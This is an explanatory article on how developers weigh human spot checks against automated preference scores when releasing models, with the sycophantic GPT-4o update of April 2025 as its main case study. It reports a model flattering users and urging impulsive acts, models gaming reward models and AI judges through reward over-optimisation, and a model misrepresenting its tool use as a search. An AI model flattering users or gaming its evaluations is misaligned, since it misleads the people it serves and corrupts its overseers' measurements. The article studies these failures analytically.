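# When human spot checks contradict automated preference scores, which should decide a release

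## What are spot checks and preference scores, and what does a release decision involve?

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images, video, speech or code in response to a request, called a prompt. Companies replace their models often, and each time someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough to release to the public. Preference scores and spot checks both provide evidence of quality for that decision. A preference score is a numerical estimate of how much people would like the model's outputs, usually based on thousands or millions of judgements. A spot check is one person's close examination of a small number of outputs or conversations.

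Human spot checks and automated preference scores can disagree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. In April 2025, the company released an update to its GPT-4o model that had scored well, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Judging which evidence deserved more weight requires knowing where each kind comes from.

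### How comparisons become a score

Preference scores mostly start from comparisons. For example, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the data behind an early image-scoring model of the same name. For each user-written prompt, trained annotators ranked four to nine generated pictures from best to worst. Each ranking was split into pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons. Any two annotators agreed on the better picture about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

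The next step is to find a number for each picture that would account for those choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If output A has the score rA and output B the score rB, then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with four pictures of an ocean, which score 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. The best picture leads the second-best by 0.3, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.3)) is about 0.57, so the formula predicts that 57 people in 100 would choose the best one over the second-best. Its lead over the worst picture is 2.6, which raises the prediction to 93 in 100. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as the book *Reinforcement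 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so a score of 0.6 means nothing on its own.

A reward model is a neural network that computes such scores from the outputs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) explains that it is typically a language model modified to produce a single number instead of text. During training, the network scores both outputs in a pair, the formula converts the difference into a probability for the one the person chose, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise that probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability, so confident mistakes affect the network most. For example, the penalty is 0.07 if the network gave the chosen picture a probability of 93%, and 2.7 if it gave 7%.

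The appeal of a reward model is that people make the comparisons once, and the fitted model can then score millions of outputs that nobody has looked at. The collections of comparisons have also grown. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, fitted their reward model to about five million votes on pictures from more than a hundred image models. Developers use reward models both to train a generator and to grade the result, which risks over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has stalled or begun to fall.

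### Other sources of scores

An AI judge needs no fitting, because it is a general language model that a developer prompts with criteria to grade or compare outputs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using one: it is cheaper and faster than human grading, and earlier research found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. The paper also warns that a judge can give highly repeatable grades that correlate only weakly with those of human raters.

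For pictures, reward models and AI judges have somewhat different weaknesses. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that prompted judges were up to 10% worse than fitted reward models at predicting which picture people had preferred. But a judge with the right instructions can check for a missing object or a wrong count, while a reward model that reduces everything to one number may miss such errors.

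In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns some users to the new model and others to the old one, then compares their ratings and behaviour. Meta ran such tests on the chat characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that each model typically received 10% of traffic for a week, while the company measured how widely people engaged with the characters and how deeply those users engaged. Twelve versions in, Meta's reward model favoured the new version's answers to user conversations 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the A/B test. Preference scores can therefore contradict one another even before experts review the answers.

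Offline evaluations and A/B tests can disagree partly because they measure different things. An offline evaluation runs both models on the same fixed set of prompts before any user sees the new one. In an A/B test, users write the prompts, and what they write depends on the answers they have been getting. Li (2026) gives an invented example in *When Both Sides Adapt*. Two models draft emails, and both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages its users to try harder requests. In the second round, most of its users ask for difficult emails, while most of the old model's users stay with routine ones. Over both rounds, the old model's success rate is about 87% and the new model's about 81%. The new model loses the A/B test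 even though it is at least as good at every kind of task. A larger sample would not help, because the two models would still be getting different prompts in the A/B test.

The remaining source is public leaderboards, the best known of which is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how voting on it works. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, here giving one score to each model instead of one to each output. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that a 100-point lead on Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and that since May 2025 the default ranking has corrected for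 voters' preference for long and heavily formatted answers.

Leaderboards can inform release decisions as well as rank released models. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allows developers to enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive the results privately once a model has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000).

Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of models that never changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, so the voters had become harder to please. But how often the stronger model won showed no trend during 2024, which is a good reason to trust comparisons over grades. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that a single score per model tends to understate how often the better of two related models wins. Llama 3 70B, a large model from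 Meta, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A new version and its predecessor are also related, so a developer comparing them does better to look at their direct contests.

A/B tests and leaderboards both rest on real human choices, and reward models learn from such choices. A conflict between scores and spot checks is therefore between aggregate measurement and close inspection, rather than between machines and people. An Arena voter's choice goes into an average without the reasons for it, whereas an expert tester can say what was wrong and look again.

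### What people do in a spot check

OpenAI informally calls its spot checks "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the company's Model Spec, its written account of how its models should behave. They spend significant time talking with each new model before launch and ask whether its replies seem helpful, respectful and consistent with that document. OpenAI concedes that this involves "an element of judgment and taste".

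Outsiders do similar work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some business customers a new model days before the public gets it, and its article *Behind the model launch* (2026) follows four of them as they test Claude Opus 4.6. Harvey, a legal software company, brought in experienced lawyers. Engineers at Lovable, whose product builds apps, set aside time to build things with the model and find where it failed; one retried a subway-mapping project that earlier models had failed at. Testers at bolt.new kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid swaying one another. These companies all supplemented the hands-on work with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or other structured tests, or by running the model in their existing workflows. The article notes that scores and impressions "don't always tell you the same thing".

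Ordinary users seem to have noticed this too. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical. Of these, 82% had tested models informally on their own prompts, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose fit with their own way of working and fit of style. The survey shows what people look for when they test by hand, but a small group of enthusiasts recruited on social media can't show how common the mismatch is among users at large. The survey also did not establish whether the feeling or the benchmark was right.

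Spot checks are especially useful because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. In an example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. An image generator that had trained against a popular reward model added a person the prompt had not mentioned, and the picture still received a high score. A person who reads the prompt and looks at the picture sees the problem at once, while a developer could write a test for it only after someone had thought of it.

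Automated methods have begun to take over some of this exploratory work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a candidate model's answers in place of the old ones, then searching the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective study, the search found one that the company had not listed: a model was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000. A few people reading conversations will miss rare failures far more often than the automated search does, but they can catch a fault that affects a large share of the outputs and that no existing test covers.

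### Random and systematic error

Spot checks and preference scores can both mislead, but they tend to do so in different ways. Random error comes from which outputs and judges happen to be in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic error comes from a biased measure, and measuring more outputs does not reduce it.

Suppose a new model is slightly worse than the old one, so that 48% of all users would prefer it if they could compare the two carefully. An AI judge favours long answers, and the new model writes longer ones, which raises its expected result by five points to 53%. With 100 comparisons, the judge's figure will usually fall within about ten points of that, between 43% and 63%. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to between 52% and 54%. The larger test is ten times as precise, but it will almost always show a preference for the worse model.

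Now let a careful reviewer with no weakness for length compare 100 pairs. The result will usually fall between 38% and 58%. It centres on the truth, but it is so imprecise that about three times in ten the reviewer too would find in favour of the worse model. (Real reviewers have systematic errors of their own, of course, so this is a generous assumption.)

Systematic errors in real evaluations can persist however many scores are collected. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a study in which AI models both answered medical questions and ranked the answers. Every judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). More rankings would narrow that interval but would not reduce the bias.

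### The choices at release

After testing, a developer can launch the model, hold it back, or fix the suspected fault and test again. Even a leading company can delay a flagship model and then release it. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models for some weeks in the summer of 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, not quality.

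A staged rollout is an option between launching and holding, in which the developer gives the model to a growing share of users and checks the results at each step. The *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* from GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers, has staff use a new model and collect feedback first, then recommends extending it to customers by percentage. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes sending perhaps a tenth of live traffic to the new model, then moving everyone across if the measurements hold up and automatically returning to the old model if they don't. This return is called a rollback, and it is still possible after a full launch if the developer has kept the old version ready to run.

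A developer deciding on a release can make two mistakes, releasing a bad model or delaying a good one. After a bad release, users live with the fault until someone notices it and the developer acts. During a needless delay, users are left with a worse, older model, and the developer loses time and perhaps customers. The second mistake is harder to see because users don't complain about an improvement they never received. Given the same evidence, a stricter release rule makes bad releases rarer but needless delays more common. Better evidence can reduce both. A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad release because fewer people use the model before the developer can withdraw it, but only if the checks at each stage detect the fault.

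## What happened when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update its testers had doubted?

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better use of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in technical subjects, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

Users complained at once that ChatGPT was lavishing unearned praise on them, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reconstruction for the *New York Times*. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

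OpenAI's staff watched the early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

Fortune (2025) reported that someone who posts as Pliny had compared the earlier and revised system prompts. The earlier one included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the revised prompt, OpenAI asked for warmth with honesty and told the model to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The new instructions could not undo the training. OpenAI later explained in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that changing a system prompt is easy but affects a model's answers less than further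 training does.

### What each test found

At the time, OpenAI put each candidate update through offline evaluations, expert testing, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. It also tested its most capable new models for severe risks, such as help with making bioweapons, and had people deliberately try to make them misbehave, which is called red teaming. The safety evaluations were the ones that could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress.

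The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Researchers inside the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely, given its earlier promises of "rigorous measurement". At the very least, the offline results should have counted for nothing on sycophancy, because the evaluations didn't measure it.

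The A/B test was relevant to the question, but its result was misleading. Engineers had made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe, and gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, over the others and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the company cared a good deal about whether users returned. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced detailed usage tracking in 2023, over the objections of colleagues who questioned why usage mattered.

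Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update that had done well in the offline evaluations and the A/B test. It released the update, and within a week it said that decision was wrong.

### The cause OpenAI proposed

OpenAI traced the flattery to the last stage of training, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, the developer rates them with several reward signals, and the training procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the answer. The signals' relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

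For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ChatGPT could give the cereal-cafe user an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 40% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.72. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has changed the main signal or decided to encourage flattery.

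OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI suspected that the combination had caused the sycophancy. Its post doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs data, which is the obvious way to find out how much that signal contributed. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same thing, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their account lends some support to OpenAI's explanation, but it comes from the same internal investigation.

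If the diagnosis is right, the A/B test was a poor check on this model. OpenAI had trained the candidates partly on users' immediate approval, then chose the one that stood out on measures that included the same approval. A version that had learned to flatter would do well at both stages. The A/B result looked like independent confirmation of the training, but much of it may have reflected the same preference that the training had rewarded.

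### How specific was the testers' objection?

OpenAI's post of 2 May and the *Times* reconstruction, published that November, agree that good user data outweighed the testers' doubts, but they differ on what the testers had said. According to OpenAI, its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In the *Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told them that HH had felt off. In their account, the model tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

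A tester who says that a model praises people too much helps the developer more than one who says it feels odd, because the specific complaint is a hypothesis the developer can test. Someone could check it the same afternoon by giving the old and new models a few dozen bad business plans.

Both accounts are imperfect evidence. OpenAI wrote its post within days of the rollback, while memories were fresh, but it had overruled its own experts and so had an interest in remembering their warning as vague. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, but those people spoke after the failure was public and could easily have misremembered a hunch as a diagnosis. The article places the Slack channel before the launch but gives no date for it.

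Both accounts could be true. OpenAI conceded that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Perhaps team members discussed it with one another, but the formal test results recorded only a worry about tone. In that case the testers had found the fault, but their finding didn't reach the people deciding on the release.

The accounts also suggest different orders of events. OpenAI's description of its process ends with the A/B test, whereas the *Times* reports that the Model Behavior team examined HH after users had already favoured it. If the *Times* is right, the testers were objecting to a version that users were known to prefer, which is harder than objecting before the results are in.

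### The restored version

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, describes the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". That model was the late March update, known internally as GG. It was sycophantic too, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman was including it when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an even older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

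The GPT-4o update of 27 March complicates the case for trusting testers. In its release notes, OpenAI cited early testers who found that the model better understood what they meant and gave clearer, more focused answers. Those testers may not have belonged to the Model Behavior team, and others may have had doubts that nobody published. Still, the human checks on that update, whatever they were, did not keep a sycophantic model from becoming the default. The March update may also have made the next one, which testers called "slightly off", harder to judge. A tester who compares a new model with one that already flatters will notice only the additional flattery, and could reasonably describe it that way.

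### What one case can support

The case shows that a model can pass a large company's offline evaluations, win its A/B test and still have a fault serious enough for the company to withdraw it within days. People who talk to a model at length can notice something those measurements miss, although this case doesn't show how often they are right.

To know that, we would need a record of how often testers felt uneasy about the other updates and how often their unease proved groundless. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, but nobody has published such a record for them or for any other company's models. The April update became famous because it went wrong. If testers had doubted an earlier update that turned out well, nobody would have had a reason to write about it.

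The missing number greatly affects how likely an objection is to be correct. Suppose that 10 updates in 100 have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers object to nine of those 10. If they also object to half of the 90 sound updates, they will raise 54 objections, and only one in six will be correct. If they object to just nine of the sound updates, half of their objections will be correct. The April case is equally compatible with both scenarios. Even if only one objection in six is correct, an objection might justify a few days of further testing, but it would be a poor reason to scrap an update.

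The A/B test may have accurately measured what its users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but vocal users are not a random sample of the roughly 500 million people who were then using ChatGPT each week. Later events suggest that many people do enjoy a warmer chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. By October, Turley was warning all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI judged HH a failure because it fell short of the behaviour the company wanted, so more precise data on user preferences would not have changed that judgement.

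The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These figures are a reason to take validation by chatbots seriously, but they don't measure the harm done by HH itself, because HH was available for less than a week and ChatGPT's troubling conversations began before it and continued after it.

### The promises and the record since

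In its May post, OpenAI committed itself to the following changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as blocking concerns. It would do so on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in final decisions.
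- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better measure whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases, it would offer an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users could try a model and comment before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its earlier statement, issued in the days after the rollback, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, offer a choice of personalities, and let the public influence ChatGPT's default behaviour.

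The clearest success is in the sycophancy test. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, OpenAI reported offline scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a direct way to reduce flattery, but if the same scoring method produced the published results, the offline improvement may partly reflect the model learning to score well on that method. The drop in live conversations is better evidence because their prompts were not chosen in advance.

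OpenAI then extended its testing to related problems. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it introduced tests for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By the time of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company was simulating long conversations in which an artificial user responds to the model's answers, and grading every reply instead of only the last. This suits faults that build up gradually, as excessive validation can.

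OpenAI has published its sycophancy results less consistently. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for new default models in ChatGPT, has sections on mental health, hallucination and several other risks, but none on sycophancy. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead who said that an update in May 2026 had brought improvements on sycophancy, but the official release note for that update mentions only readability, pacing and a more natural style. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these documents whether ChatGPT has become more or less sycophantic since GPT-5.

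OpenAI now announces small updates more fully than it once did. In August 2024, it introduced a new version of GPT-4o under the heading "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it did not know how to describe the differences in detail. By contrast, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) covers a February 2026 change to tone that Altman called "Not a huge change". The following month, OpenAI's notes included an entry about reducing teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

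OpenAI has not always kept its promises. On 10 January 2026, it shortened the time that one of its models spent thinking before answering, because users preferred faster responses, and by mistake also shortened it for people who had chosen extended thinking. OpenAI first mentioned the change in its notes in an entry dated 4 February, when it announced that it had corrected the mistake. It has done worse at keeping its promise to explain known limitations. It frankly listed the limitations of a June 2025 voice update, including stray sounds that resembled advertisements or background music, but its notes for the 2026 updates to ChatGPT's everyday Instant models have no such list.

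Users did get their choice of personalities, and in September 2025 OpenAI revised parts of the Model Spec after a public consultation. Evidence of the alpha phase is harder to find. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release, but OpenAI's release notes mention no opt-in phase for ordinary users. There is also little public evidence that OpenAI now gives long-term satisfaction more weight. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one goal in the memo that accompanied Turley's October warning was to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

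The remaining promises, to listen more to testers and to let their findings block a launch, bear most directly on the April decision. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks", so it has remembered the lesson. Its release notes through August 2026 mention no launch that it delayed or cancelled because testers disliked a model's behaviour. This is weak evidence that no such launch was blocked, since a company rarely writes a release note for something it did not release. The notes do record a second rollback, in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a week-old version of its o4-mini model after automated monitoring of live traffic, rather than spot checks, detected a rise in flagged content.

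The August 2026 release is a closer comparison, although the doubts came from a test rather than a person. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the new GPT-5.6 Sol model broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it was replacing. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use. OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during experiments with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The company had again given live evidence more weight than a warning from before the launch. This time, however, it had looked for bad replies in the live experiments instead of relying on users' approval, and it published the conflicting result on the day of the release.

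## Why can a preference score be precise and still wrong?

The error in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was probably systematic, so a larger test would not have removed it. One can calculate how many careful human judgements a score with such an error is worth.

### What a biased score is worth

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It has two parts:

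mean squared error = bias² + variance

An automated score from hundreds of thousands of outputs has almost no variance, so if its bias is b, its squared error is about b². An average of n human judgements has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single judgement. If the people have no bias, that is their entire squared error. The two methods are equally accurate when b² = σ²/n, which gives

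n = σ²/b²

In a win rate, each judgement counts as 1 if the person prefers the new model and 0 otherwise. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the true win rate. This is about 0.25 when the models are close, so the average of n independent, unbiased human judgements has an expected squared error of about 0.25/n. An automated score with a bias of 5 percentage points has an expected squared error of at least 0.05², or 0.0025, however many comparisons it uses. The two errors are equal when n is 0.25/0.0025, or 100, so 100 unbiased human comparisons are about as accurate as a million automated ones.

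| Bias of the score | Human judgements of equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 2 points | 625 |
| 1 point | 2,500 |

This supports spot checks only under two generous assumptions. The first is that the human judgements are unbiased, so the average of enough of them would equal the quality the developer cares about. The second is that they are independent. Ten people who all judge the same ten prompts make 100 judgements, but they supply less information than 100 people who each judge a different prompt.

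The developer also rarely knows b. They can estimate it by comparing the score with human judgements, but this takes more judgements than the table suggests. With 100 judgements, the human average has a standard error of 5 points, so a five-point gap between that average and the score could easily be chance. It takes about 400 judgements for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

Finally, a release decision depends on which model is better, and squared error is only a rough guide to that. If 60% of users would truly prefer the new model, a score with a five-point bias shows 55% or 65%, so the right model still comes out ahead. A sample of 100 human judgements would favour the wrong model about 2% of the time. But when the true figure was 48%, as in the earlier example of a judge that favoured long answers, the same bias put the worse model ahead. Bias is most likely to change the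 decision when the two models are close, as a good model and its new version often are.

### Choosing the winner inflates its score

So far the developer has had only one candidate, but engineers often train many versions and promote the one with the best score, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update. The winner's score is then too high on average, even if the scores are unbiased on average across all the candidates.

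To see why, let each candidate's score be its quality plus an error, with both measured from the average candidate. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a formula in the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the quality to expect from a given score:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

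When true quality and scoring error have equal variance, a candidate's expected quality is half its score. A candidate can get the highest score by being good or by being lucky, and under these assumptions each accounts for half of the winning score on average.

With ten candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error, the best score is on average 2.18 above the mean, but the winner's real quality is on average only 1.09 above it. Selection still helps, because a candidate picked at random would on average be at the mean. The truly best of the ten would average 1.54 above it. However, the winner's score can mislead a developer who compares it with the current model's quality. If long experience has shown that the current model is 1.5 above the mean, the winner will on average appear 0.68 better but actually be 0.41 worse.

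A second test with new prompts can correct some errors in a preference score. If the winning model scored well because the first prompts happened to suit it, its score will fall on the new ones. But if it won because it writes long answers and the AI judge favours length, the judge will favour it again whichever prompts the developer chooses.

Errors of this simple kind can't explain why real quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. As they point out, the formula implies that quality always rises with the score, just more slowly.

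### What happens when a developer trains against the score

Measuring that fall with real people would have taken too many judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models.

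They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using a distance d equal to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 about 3.2.

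The gold score's improvement over the original model, R, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the reward model's flaws overtake them. The formulas imply that the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning gain lasts longer past its peak, disappearing at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Meanwhile, the score the developer is optimising keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

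They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model could learn to reward length. Optimisation would then produce answers far longer than any in the data, and length would no longer indicate quality. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but training the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, did not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to these direct methods.

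More comparisons help less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, or d². Whichever term is smaller sets the limit, so optimising beyond log M brings no further gain and risks a loss. They tested the role of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and M itself for only 57.1%. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the logarithm.)

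Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%. Doubling √log M from its value at 600 would take 130 billion comparisons. These preferences came from a reward model, and people's preferences may be harder to learn, but it seems unlikely that collecting more comparisons alone can make heavy optimisation safe.

AI judges have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap judge that graded each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another company both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about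 22 points from its peak.

The change of direction is better evidence than the gap between the judges, because the gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. A judge that is always ten points too harsh lowers the whole curve by ten points, but it can't turn a rising curve into a falling one. The stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers and found them becoming more uniform and template-like. Many of the criteria were generic, such as whether an answer was well organised, which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy list.

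As a remedy, they left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always worked. On the science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points, but the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows over-optimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round brings a smaller improvement.

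Over-optimisation can also happen without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case in which editing a prompt raised a model's score for well-aligned explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects. The paper also cautions that optimising an imperfect score doesn't always reduce quality. Depending on how the score's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours, quality may improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Developers therefore can't assume that a high score is a bad sign, and they have to check quality by some other means.

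### Immediate approval and lasting benefit

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model imperfectly approximated the gold standard. Human ratings may themselves be a flawed standard, because people can approve of an answer that doesn't help them.

Shopping is a convenient setting for studying this because a product either meets the customer's needs or it doesn't. *RLHS* (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, with another AI model playing the customers. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customers had found out more about what they had bought. Two hundred people then each tried one of the versions. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn a product's features only by asking the chatbot.

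Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. An A/B test that stopped at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between them.

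Flattery is harder to study because the user has no product to return. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But the sycophantic advice harmed their judgement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) recounts that such advice about personal conflicts left people more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

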